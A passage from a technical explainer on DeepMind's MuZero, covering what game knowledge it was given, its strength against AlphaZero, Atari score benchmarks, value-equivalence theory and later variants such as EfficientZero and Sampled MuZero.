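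MuZero's chess input included the last 100 positions, up from eight in AlphaZero. This number matches a rule that allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. MuZero still had to learn how the history affected the result, but someone who knew the rule chose how much history to include.

The search also relied on a rule of the board games that is missing from the list of three, which is that the two players strictly alternate turns. It has to track whose turn it is at every imagined position because it reverses the sign of the value when the turn passes to the opponent. The learned model doesn't predict whose turn it is, so the pseudocode works it out from the sequence of actions. This is easy in chess, Go and shogi, but in Dots and Boxes, where completing a box earns another turn, the designers would have to add more of the rules or train the model to predict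 whose turn comes next.

A few smaller settings also reflect knowledge of the games. The pseudocode gives the search the lowest and highest possible values in a board game, −1 and +1, though according to a comment this isn't strictly necessary. It stops chess and shogi games after 512 moves and Go games after 722. The random noise at the root has a different setting for each board game. Silver and colleagues had based these settings on the typical number of legal moves.

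### Results, restarts and practice

MuZero received no definition of checkmate or scoring rule for Go, only a reward of +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. It had to learn which positions tended to lead to which result. DeepMind's announcement disclosed these rewards, listing them with observations as part of the experience MuZero learns from. But somebody had to write the code that recognized a win, and MuZero depended on that code in every game.

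MuZero could also start again any number of times. Each self-play game in the pseudocode begins from the initial position, and a loss has no consequence beyond the reward of −1.

Restarts are useful only if there is time for many of them, and MuZero practised a great deal. At 60 frames per second, the 20 billion frames of each Atari run would take about ten and a half years of continuous play. Games were capped at 30 minutes, so each run included at least 185,000 of them. The run took 12 hours, so the copies of the game together ran about 7,700 times faster than a real console. Even the 200 million frames of MuZero Reanalyze amount to 39 days of continuous play.

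For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to produce self-play games and 16 to train the network on them. Playing took far more computation than learning because each move required a full search. AlphaZero, a reasonable guide to the number of games involved, took about 20 million to reach superhuman chess, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person playing ten games a day would need almost 5,500 years to play that many.

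Atari requires much less hardware, using 32 TPUs for play and eight for training. Schrittwieser told IEEE Spectrum that training on one Atari game would take two to three weeks on a single GPU, the kind of chip found in gaming computers. Later systems need much less practice, but the original results depended on an environment that could run quickly, cheaply and without supervision.

In the table below, "given" means the designers or the referee supplied the ingredient directly. "Through experience" means MuZero received it only as the outcome of a real action, and "learned" means the network had to infer it from those outcomes.

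| Ingredient | Go, chess and shogi | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Set of possible actions | given | given |
| Form of the observations | given, with labeled pieces or stones | given, as unlabeled pixels |
| Legal moves in the real position | given | not needed |
| Legal moves in imagined positions | learned | not needed |
| Whose turn it is, including in imagined positions | given | not needed |
| New games on demand | given | given |
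| Next board or screen after a real action | through experience | through experience |
| Final result or points | through experience | through experience |
| Effect of an imagined action | learned | learned |
| Value of an imagined position after the game has ended | learned | learned |
| Policy and value | learned | learned |

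## Did losing the rules cost any playing strength?

Losing the rules did not measurably weaken MuZero in chess, shogi or Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. The two programs have much the same search, the same style of network and the same way of producing training games, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment on how much the rules contribute to playing strength, although a few other things changed too.

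### The comparison with AlphaZero

Both programs made 800 passes of the search per move, which took about a tenth of a second. DeepMind ran a tournament between successive versions of MuZero and a fixed opponent, then converted the results into Elo ratings. Under the Elo formula, a player with rating $e_a$ beats a player with rating $e_b$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_b - e_a)/400}}$$

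A player is expected to score 50% against an opponent with the same Elo rating, and 53% with a 20-point lead. Telling a 53% player from an equal one would take roughly 1,200 games without draws, so the finding that MuZero "matched" AlphaZero rules out a large gap in strength but perhaps not a small one.

The paper also doesn't make clear which programs MuZero played. The caption of the main chart names AlphaZero as the opponent in all three board games, but the appendix lists Stockfish for chess, Elmo for shogi and AlphaZero for Go, with their ratings anchored to published values. If the appendix is right, MuZero played AlphaZero only in Go, and its comparisons with AlphaZero in chess and shogi were indirect.

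The networks also differed. AlphaZero's had 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their output to their input. MuZero's representation function $h$ and dynamics function $g$ had 16 each. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that MuZero therefore did less computation per position in the search tree, which makes its result in Go more impressive. But AlphaZero's network processed each board from scratch, while $g$ builds on the previous hidden state. By the time MuZero evaluates a position three moves ahead, the information has passed through 64 blocks, 16 in $h$ and 48 in three runs of $g$. Schrittwieser and colleagues similarly suggest that MuZero may store computation in the tree and use each run of $g$ to analyse the position further. If so, this advantage could have hidden a small loss from planning without the rules.

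MuZero's longer history of positions in chess is another difference, though it partly made up for the missing rules.

The chart shows AlphaZero only as a horizontal line at its final strength, so it can't show whether MuZero needed more practice than AlphaZero to reach that level. One might expect MuZero to need more, since it also had to learn the dynamics.

### A game in which the rules helped

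*MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) independently compared AlphaZero and MuZero after the same amount of training. It used its own versions of both programs and ran them on one machine with four graphics cards. The networks were small, with three residual blocks, and each program trained on 600,000 self-play games, compared with about 44 million for the original AlphaZero's chess training. Both used 200 passes per move in training and 400 in the test matches.

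The two programs were about equally strong in 9 × 9 Go, but AlphaZero was clearly stronger in Othello. Wu and colleagues think this may be because an Othello move often flips pieces all over the board, whereas a Go move usually just adds a stone, so $g$ has more to learn in Othello. They didn't test this explanation directly.

The gap in Othello is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, because it reappeared in a second pair of programs. These used the Gumbel method, which chooses the actions to search in a different way and still improves the policy when there are very few passes. The AlphaZero version was again generally better in Othello. In Go, the MuZero version was better than the AlphaZero version with 16 passes per move, but with two passes it was the weakest of the six programs tested. Wu and colleagues suggest that two passes may be too few for learning the dynamics.

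So knowing the rules can improve play, at least for a small program with limited training. DeepMind didn't test MuZero on Othello, and it is hard to say whether training on a thousand TPUs would have closed the gap.

### Longer searches

Searches of 800 passes may not go deep enough to expose a learned model's mistakes. AlphaZero's positions stay exact at any search depth, but MuZero's training checks its predictions only five steps ahead. *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, which used small networks and the MiniZero code, found that search trees in Go and Gomoku averaged 15 moves deep at 400 passes and 30 at over 10,000.

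Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained Go versions of MuZero and AlphaZero up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches used in training. MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero at every time limit, which is probably better evidence for the learned model than the original match.

In Atari, by contrast, when Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the number of passes for the finished programs, the average score rose until about 100 passes, then levelled off and eventually fell slightly. MuZero played well even with a single pass, which amounts to following the policy without planning. They presume that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, but another possibility is that looking far ahead doesn't help much in many Atari games. A version of MuZero that planned with the Atari emulator itself, as AlphaZero planned with the rules, would help separate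 these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* offers some support for the first explanation. Larger searches made the program stronger in 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where it already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the searches reached thousands of passes. If these games just didn't need much planning, the extra passes should not have lowered the scores.

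Planning can also lower a score. In the shooting game Phoenix, Wu and colleagues found that MuZero with 50 passes learned to stay at the far left of the screen, out of reach of the boss's bullets. It survived a long time and averaged 3,837 points. A Gumbel version with two passes kept drifting toward the boss and died sooner, but it learned to attack and averaged 20,722. Giving the Gumbel version 50 passes removed most of this advantage, so the number of passes seems to matter more here than the method.

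More search during *training* did help in the one Atari game where DeepMind tested it. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained several copies of MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man with different numbers of passes, then tested them all with 50. The copies trained with more passes learned faster. Six passes were too few to try all eight of the game's possible actions, but still enough to learn an effective policy.

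### The Atari scores

AlphaZero never played Atari, so these games can't show how losing the rules affected playing strength. They show whether planning with a learned model beats not planning. The previous best program, R2D2, used Q-learning without a model or search.

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games with about half as much practice. In an experiment on Ms. Pac-Man, Q-learning replaced MuZero's own training. The altered program scored lower than MuZero but ended with the same score as R2D2, so it didn't lose merely because it was a poor version of Q-learning. This makes it more likely that planning was responsible for MuZero's advantage over R2D2.

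To average over games with such different scoring, researchers use the human-normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%, compared with 1,921% and 4,025% for R2D2. With 200 million frames per game, the Reanalyze variant had a median of 731%, while the best earlier program trained on that many frames had 431%.

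A small gap between random play and the human tester inflates these percentages. In Time Pilot, random play scores 3,568 points and the human tester scored 5,229, a difference of only 1,661. MuZero's 476,764 points therefore count as 28,487%, which adds 500 percentage points to the mean. Eight games account for more than half of the mean.

The mean also hides failure. The individual scores put MuZero above the human tester in 51 games and below in six. If it had reached exactly 100% in all six, its mean would have risen by just 12 percentage points and its median would not have moved. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, therefore also computed a capped mean, in which no game can count for more than 100%. MuZero had the highest ordinary mean of the six programs they compared and the lowest capped mean, 89.9%. (Their ordinary averages for MuZero are higher than those in its own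 paper, and at least one figure looks like a slip. They put Beam Rider at 27,469%, ten times the percentage in MuZero's table.)

Wu and colleagues also trained their small MuZero on all 57 games, and its mean score was 485%. That is about a tenth of DeepMind's figure, but they used a much smaller network and 15 million frames per game instead of 20 billion. In a few games their program scored nearly as well as DeepMind's. It averaged 99 points in Boxing and 2,274 in Enduro, compared with 100 and 2,382 for DeepMind's.

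### How good was the human tester?

A score of 100% means equalling the tester whose results DeepMind had used for an earlier Atari program. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) call this a beginner's standard and compare it with registered human world records. On this scale, the median record is about 4,400% and the mean is about 99,300%. MuZero's median is less than half the median record, and its mean is about a twentieth of the mean record.

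The record holders might not beat MuZero under equal conditions. Toromanoff and colleagues note that people set these records over several hours, whereas researchers usually stop a program after 30 minutes. In games like Atlantis, a good program never dies, so its score depends mostly on how long it is allowed to play. But "superhuman" means less in Atari than in Go, where AlphaGo had beaten one of the best players in the world.

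Some comparisons between programs are doubtful too. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the score in Asterix resets to zero when it reaches a million, so a program that plays almost perfectly can end a game with any score. R2D2 averaged 999,153 points and MuZero 998,425, but that difference probably has little to do with skill.

They also warn that the emulator is deterministic, so a program can score well by memorising a successful sequence of actions. To prevent this, they recommend repeating the previous action at random a quarter of the time. DeepMind instead began each MuZero test game with up to 30 frames of doing nothing, and ran a separate test that started from positions human experts had reached. Starting from human positions lowered some scores considerably (Gravitar fell from 205% to 110%), but MuZero still beat the human tester in the same 51 games.

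### What came after MuZero

R2D2 had already beaten the human tester in 52 games, one more than MuZero. In March 2020, four months after the MuZero preprint, Agent57 became the first program to beat the tester in all 57. MEME, described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022), later did the same with far less practice. Agent57 and MEME are both DeepMind programs that build on R2D2, and neither plans with a model.

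| Program | Frames per game | Median | Mean | Games above the human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% | 52 |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% | 51 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 1,933% | 4,766% | 57 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 1,185% | 4,087% | 57 |
| MuZero, 2021 version | 200 million | 1,006% | 2,856% | 49 |
| MEME, shorter run | 200 million | 848% | 3,305% | 54 |

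The 2021 version of MuZero improved on the original Reanalyze's median of 731%. MuZero still had the highest mean and median in Kapturowski and colleagues' 2022 comparison, so the ranking at that time depended on whether one valued very high scores more than competence in every game.

Agent57 took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to pass the human tester in its last game, Skiing. MEME passed the tester in every game within 390 million frames, or about 75 days.

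## Did MuZero learn the rules of the game?

MuZero learned enough about the dynamics of its games to plan well, but its training loss did not require it to model anything that had no effect on rewards, values or policies. What it learned should therefore be judged by a weaker standard than the ability to predict everything that happens next.

### When is a model good enough?

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to judge a model only by the planning it will be used for. Their definition rests on the Bellman update, a calculation that looks one step ahead. Take a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each situation. The update replaces the number for situation $s$ with

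$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\big]$$

Here $A$ is an action drawn from the policy, $r$ is the reward for it, $S'$ is the situation it leads to, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over possible actions and outcomes. MuZero's backup computes the same sum along a single path of the search tree.

A learned model has its own rewards and its own dynamics, so it produces its own version of the update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if the two versions always agree:

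$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

For any policy from the first set and any way of scoring situations from the second, looking one step ahead in the model must give the same number as looking one step ahead in reality.

Fewer models pass this test as the two sets grow. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model passes, which defeats the purpose. But most functions are irrelevant to planning, because they aren't the value of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore dropped the functions and kept only the policies. A model is properly value equivalent if every policy in the set is worth the same in the model as in the environment:

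$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

Here $v_\pi$ is the policy's expected total discounted reward in the environment, and $\tilde{v}_\pi$ is the total that the model predicts. Many different models can pass this test even when the set contains every policy. All of them are good enough for planning, because a model that gets every policy's value right also ranks the policies correctly, so the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment.

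### A room with a lamp

Suppose a room contains a button and a lamp with a switch. At each step, the agent either presses the button, which earns 1 point, or flips the switch, which earns nothing and turns the lamp on or off. With a discount of 0.9, pressing the button forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

A learned model could leave out the lamp. In this model, pressing the button earns 1 point, and flipping the switch earns nothing and changes nothing. The model gets the room's dynamics wrong, since flipping the switch does change something, but it correctly predicts the reward of every sequence of actions. It would make no errors on reward or value in training, and an agent planning with it would press the button forever, which is optimal.

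Then someone changes the reward. The button no longer earns anything, and the agent gets 1 point for every action that leaves the lamp on. The room's dynamics stay the same. An agent with a perfect model could plug in the new reward and immediately plan to flip the switch and then leave it alone. The model without the lamp can't represent the new reward, because its state is the same whether the lamp is on or off. In random play, each action leaves the lamp on half the time, so if the model's reward predictions are retrained on that play, it predicts 0.5 points for either action and every plan looks equally good.

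| Plan, starting with the lamp off | Old reward, true value | Old reward, model | New reward, true value | New reward, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the button | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always flip the switch | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Flip once, then always press | 9 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The set of policies matters even under the old reward. Consider a policy that watches the lamp, flipping the switch when the lamp is off and pressing the button when it is on. Starting in the dark, this policy is really worth 9. In the model the lamp never comes on, so the policy flips the switch forever and is worth 0. The model is therefore properly value equivalent only for policies that ignore the lamp. That is enough here, because one of those policies is optimal. Grimm and colleagues prove a general result of this kind: if some feature of the environment never affects the value of any policy in the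 set, there are properly value-equivalent models that get that feature wrong. The stricter one-step definition, applied to all functions, would rule such models out. (A function that gives 1 to a lit room and 0 to a dark one would expose the missing lamp in a single update.)

So whatever rules MuZero learned, it learned them relative to a reward. In Go this may make little difference, since almost any stone on the board can affect who wins. An Atari screen has more things like the lamp, such as scenery and the displayed score. The loss also includes the search's visit counts, so MuZero's model has to keep whatever its policy depends on. But a program that has learned to press the button doesn't need the lamp for its policy either.

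### What MuZero's training guarantees

Grimm and colleagues connect this theory to MuZero through a loss of their own. Start from the correct values of a policy, run the model forward $k$ steps under that policy, and add up the predicted rewards and the value at the end. If the model is right, the total equals the value at the start. Their loss measures the difference:

$$\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{\,k}\, v_\pi \rVert$$

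MuZero's training makes a similar comparison at each of its five imagined steps. Grimm and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the loss that measures error in the values, so reducing MuZero's loss to zero would also remove that error. They used this connection to modify MuZero and got a small but significant improvement on Atari.

The guarantee of optimal planning requires more than this, however. It holds if the set of policies includes every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. If even one is missing, it might be the only optimal policy. The model could then underestimate its value, and planning would select a worse policy. MuZero's data come from the policies it has played, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

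The loss itself may also be a problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports a 2025 analysis by Voelcker and colleagues, which found that the model that minimizes MuZero's loss is not in general the one with the smallest value error. A model trained only on value targets is also not trained to stay accurate once the policy drifts away from the one that produced the data.

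### How accurate is the model away from its own play?

Jinke He and colleagues tested this directly. They trained 30 copies of MuZero on Cart Pole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart, and 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, where it lands a spacecraft. They also trained 20 on the Atari game Breakout, though the appendix lists only ten random seeds. The first two tasks are tiny by MuZero's standards, and the models trained on them had hidden states of only eight and ten numbers.

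The test compares the rewards that the model predicts for a sequence of $h$ actions with the rewards that the environment really returns:

$$\text{error} = \Big|\, \sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1} u_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1} r^k \,\Big|$$

As before, $u$ is the real reward and $r$ is the predicted one. The test uses no value estimate for what happens after the last step, so it isolates the dynamics function $g$ and the hidden state $g$ starts from. He and colleagues evaluated a policy by averaging over the action sequences it would produce.

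The model should be most accurate for the policy that gathered its data. Its error for that policy was close to zero over one or two steps, but grew steadily as the number of steps increased to the number used in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the program's own policy.

Next they took every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. Cart Pole has two actions, so there were 256 sequences from each situation. In all three games, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the program then took unlikely actions less often and learned less about them.

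Most of those unlikely sequences are bad play, and a program can misjudge how bad its worst moves are and still play well. A further test avoids this objection. He and colleagues saved each program at many stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate on the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the later, better policies. These errors matter more, because a search can hardly find a better policy if its model doesn't assign that policy a higher value. The pattern was weaker in Breakout over five steps, perhaps because so few rewards arrive in that time. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the pattern was easier to see.

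### How the policy protects the search

Two experiments by He and colleagues suggest why errors of this kind often don't mislead the search. In the first, they simplified the search by replacing the value estimates at the end of each pass with random play inside the model. They ran this search with and without the policy's guidance, using either the learned model or the true dynamics.

Without guidance, the search had to rely on the model everywhere. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, search with the learned model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than search with the true dynamics did. In Breakout it never did better than the policy alone. The complete MuZero played substantially better with search than without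 it in all three games, so some of that gain probably came from the value estimates rather than the model.

The second experiment measured the model's error along the paths that the search took in Cart Pole. With the policy's guidance, the search stayed closer to familiar actions, and the error was smaller. MuZero's policy points the search toward good moves, as AlphaZero's does, and therefore also keeps it in the region where the model is most reliable. However, this guidance makes the search less likely to find a good plan to which the policy assigns a low probability.

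Jinke He and colleagues speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the network a better representation for its policy and values, and only secondarily through planning. They also cite an earlier study by Hamrick and colleagues, which found that planning helps MuZero mostly during training, by producing more informative games and better targets. In most of the tasks studied, search added little once training was finished. One harmless explanation is that the policy was already about as good as it could be, so search could not improve it.

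None of these experiments involved Go, chess or shogi. In Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero even with searches a hundred times longer than those in training, which would be surprising if its model were as fragile there as in Lunar Lander. Self-play may help because the changing opponent produces more varied positions, but these studies didn't test that.

### Turning hidden states back into boards

Another way to find out what the model learned is to decode its hidden states. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a board or screen, and trained one program each for 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The decoder can draw the hidden state the model produces after any number of steps.

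For positions typical of the end of training, the decoded stones were in the right places. In Go and Gomoku, they were reliable for the first few imagined moves but had become blurry after 20. When the model ran through a whole game from the opening without receiving the real board again, a rough two-dimensional summary of the decoded boards still followed the real game closely. The study concludes that the model effectively learned the rules of the two board games, although such a summary can hide a misplaced stone.

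The Atari models were much worse. The pictures stayed close to the real game only when the model restarted from a real screen every five steps, the number used in training. Beyond five steps, small moving objects such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and the ball in Pong blurred or vanished. The displayed score, which a player can safely ignore, did too.

A blurry picture doesn't prove that the information is missing. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even for the present screen, with no imagined steps. But that program averaged 359 points, which would be hard to do without information about where the ball was. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

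A clear picture is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the decoder changed what the model learned. Training adjusted the hidden state to reduce the decoder's errors, which pushed these programs to store the board in a way that the original MuZero's training did not. In Atari, the decoder's loss was multiplied by 25, and a further term pulled each imagined hidden state toward the one computed from the real screen. (De Vries and colleagues had proposed both additions in 2021, after finding that the two kinds of hidden state often drift apart.) In Go, when the decoder's loss had less weight, some stones appeared in the wrong place around a ko, a position where the rules forbid an immediate recapture. Yet of the eight versions of the Go program, the one with the smallest weight on the decoder had the highest rating, 1,131 Elo. The ratings showed no clear trend, so drawing the board accurately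 and playing well seem to be largely separate skills.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, studied a program closer to the original. They attached a decoder to MuZero without letting it influence the hidden state, and used two games from Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate their own levels. In one, Chaser, the hidden state recorded the exact position of the player's character at the present moment, but not five steps later. Training the model to reproduce the screen fixed this.

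Better pictures raised the average score on new levels of one game, Climber, from 0.42 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but the score in the other game, Chaser, stayed at 0.24. Training the model to predict a compressed version of the future screen raised the Chaser score to 0.89.

### Why the errors don't ruin play

The decoded search trees from Gomoku include illegal moves. One places a stone on an occupied point, and the decoded board becomes blurry. In another, White completes five in a row after Black has already won, but the model's value still correctly favors Black. Values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. The model kept the information needed to choose a move, even without a clear representation of the board.

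In ordinary positions, *Demystifying MuZero Planning* gives much of the credit to the way the search averages values over many visits. If the true value of a move is $\mu$ and the model's errors on $n$ visits are $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, the average is

$$\bar{X} = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

If the model overrates one position by 0.3 and underrates two others by 0.1 and 0.2, each estimate is wrong, but the errors cancel in the average. In Go, averaging values over 15 or 30 imagined steps gave a much smaller error than a single value did, even though the later values were individually less accurate.

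Averaging can't remove errors that are all in the same direction. In Pong, averaging made no real difference because the model's values were consistently too high or too low. But the error stayed within a narrow range, and an equal error on every move doesn't change which move looks best. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, where thousands of passes lowered the score, the errors may have accumulated faster than averaging could reduce them.

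### New levels and new rewards

If MuZero learned the rules of a game rather than the particular levels it practiced on, it should cope with new levels. The levels of a Procgen game differ in layout and appearance but share the same logic, so walls always block the way and coins always give a reward. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on different numbers of levels and tested it on levels it had never seen. They repeated the experiment while also training MuZero to reproduce the screen.

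| Training levels | MuZero, training levels | MuZero, new levels | MuZero with screen reproduction, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

With ten levels, MuZero seems to have learned the levels and very little about the game. More variety closed most of the gap. The last column is awkward for the idea that a model needs only what affects reward. In principle that is true, but Anand and colleagues suggest that in complex, varied games it may be hard to learn even the relevant dynamics from reward alone. (The results for 10 and 100 levels come from single training runs.)

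MuZero still did better than a version that used Q-learning and no model, which scored 0.36 on new levels after training on 500. When Anand and colleagues had the Q-learning version also learn a five-step model, without planning, its score rose to 0.45. Almost two-thirds of MuZero's advantage therefore appeared without planning, which fits the speculation that the model helps largely by improving the network's representation.

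A change of reward is closer to the lamp example. Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for the same robot arm, such as picking up or pushing an object. The tasks involve similar objects but have different reward functions. The researchers trained MuZero on 10 or 45 of the tasks and tested it on others, first without further training and then after 10 million frames of practice on the new tasks.

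| Success rate | MuZero, 10 tasks | Q-learning, 10 tasks | MuZero, 45 tasks | Q-learning, 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 97.6% | 85.2% | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| New tasks, no further training | 26.5% | 6.8% | 17.7% | 10.8% |
| New tasks, after practice | 94.1% | 80.1% | 76.7% | 78.1% |

MuZero's success rate fell by about three-quarters when the reward changed, then recovered with further training. Programs that had trained on other tasks learned the new ones faster than programs starting from scratch, so some of their earlier learning carried over.

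One possible explanation for the fall, as in the lamp example, is that the model gives too much weight to the features that mattered for the old tasks. Anand and colleagues consider this explanation, and also mention that the training data came mostly from behavior suited to those tasks and that the program could remember only the last 15 frames. If missing details were the main problem, training the model to reproduce the screen should have helped a good deal, but it left success on new tasks almost unchanged before practice, at 25.0% and 18.5%, and added only a few points after practice.

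The remaining explanation is that MuZero was not given the new reward function. Even a robot arm with a perfect model of how objects move must learn by trial and error whether to push the object or pick it up. A cleaner test of the lamp argument would give MuZero the new reward function in advance, so any failure could only come from the model.

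## Does MuZero answer the objection that games have closed rules?

MuZero answers one part of the closed-rules objection. Critics who said that games were too tidy to tell us much about other tasks were making at least four claims:

- Planning needs a perfect simulator, such as the rules of chess.
- Training needs a cheap and faithful place to practise, where the program can play millions of times under the conditions it will later face.
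- Success needs an environment without chance or hidden information, and a short list of possible actions.
- Success needs a closed world, where nothing outside the game can affect the outcome.

MuZero refutes the claim about simulators for the games it played, but it does not refute the other claims. Researchers have since built programs that need less practice, or that handle chance and very large numbers of actions.

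### Planning without a perfect simulator

Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that earlier planning programs could not be used directly in robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants because the programs depended on known rules or an accurate simulator. After MuZero matched AlphaZero with a learned model, the researchers concluded that the method was "potentially paving the way" toward real-world problems that have no perfect simulator.

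Every game in the paper has a perfect simulator, though, and MuZero practised in it. The experiments therefore show only that a program can plan without the simulator in which it trained. A defender could reply that practice requires much less of an environment than planning does. AlphaZero's search jumped freely between imagined positions. A robot in a real kitchen can't do that, because after dropping a glass it can't go back and try a gentler grip. MuZero's training needs only an environment that runs forward and returns a reward. A kitchen does run forward, although practising there would be slow and broken glasses would cost money.

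This reply seems right, but it moves the dispute to the cost of practice.

### Learning from less practice

MuZero's scores fall sharply when it has less practice. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, the 2021 version had a median human-normalised score of 1,006% with 200 million frames per game and 127% with 20 million, using the same amount of computation. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) limited training to 400,000 frames, about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games, and its own implementation of MuZero had a median score of 23%.

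They then changed MuZero in three ways and called the result EfficientZero. The most important change adds a term to the loss. MuZero's original loss never compares an imagined situation with the real one that follows. EfficientZero makes this comparison between hidden states, so it doesn't have to draw the screen:

$$\text{consistency loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} d\big(s^k,\; h(o_1,\dots,o_{t+k})\big)$$

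Here $s^k$ is the hidden state that the dynamics function $g$ produces after $k$ imagined actions. The other hidden state comes from the real screens up to that moment, and $d$ measures the distance between them. Training moves the imagined state toward the real one and holds the real one fixed, which helps stop the network from giving every screen the same hidden state. This gives the model at least a few hundred numbers to match at every step, even when there is no reward.

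EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over the next several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, anyone who sees the ball heading past a motionless paddle can tell the player will lose a point, but not on which frame. The remaining change corrects the value targets from old games, which contain rewards that an earlier, usually weaker policy earned. The older the game, the fewer of its rewards EfficientZero uses, and a new search with the current network estimates the rest.

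| Two hours of play, 26 games | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 109% | 194% |
| without the correction for old games | 84% | 147% |
| without summed rewards | 55% | 148% |
| without the consistency loss | 34% | 88% |
| MuZero | 23% | 56% |

Removing the consistency loss hurt performance the most. Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder on the finished networks without changing them. If a network had been trained with the consistency loss, the decoder could roughly reconstruct the screen from imagined hidden states; otherwise, it could do so only from the present one. Two hours of play evidently contain too few rewards to learn a good model without this loss.

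The comparison with people is fairer here than in most Atari research, because the human tester also had about two hours to get used to each game. EfficientZero beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games, but in Private Eye it scored 97 points to the tester's 69,571. EfficientZero spent its two hours of practice in the same emulator used for the test, so the result shows that practice can be short, but not that it can differ from the real task.

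MuZero Unplugged learns only from recordings, without practising. The recordings show DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, learning to play 46 Atari games. MuZero Unplugged reached a median score of 265%, compared with 54% for the same network trained to imitate the recorded actions. It also played much better than DQN, doing at least as well in 44 of the 46 games.

But these recordings contained 200 million frames per game, and they came from DQN, a program that had practised in the emulator. With 1% of the frames, MuZero Unplugged scored −16 in Pong, while a rival method designed for recorded data scored 19. With 10%, MuZero Unplugged scored 16. The recordings must also contain a variety of actions, because the network can't learn the reward for an action that DQN never took.

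*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) lists conditions in which MuZero Unplugged may do badly, including recordings that cover too little of the game and games that involve chance. Its method replaced the tree search with a single step of lookahead in the learned model and scored 43% higher than MuZero Unplugged on the Atari recordings. One likely reason is that MuZero Unplugged learns only from recordings, so it can't correct its model by trying an overrated action and seeing what happens, as ordinary MuZero does. A longer search then gives it more chances to find an action that its model overrates.

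### Larger sets of actions

MuZero's search lists every action at each position, which is possible with 362 moves in Go or 18 joystick actions in Atari. A robot's joints can take any angle, so its actions can't all be listed. Even five settings for each of 21 joints would give about 480 trillion combinations.

Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions from the policy at each position and searches only those. The sampling requires a correction. Ordinary MuZero gives likely actions a larger bonus in the search. If the search draws its actions from the policy, likely ones already turn up more often, and the larger bonus would count the policy twice. Sampled MuZero therefore replaces the prior $\pi(a)$ with

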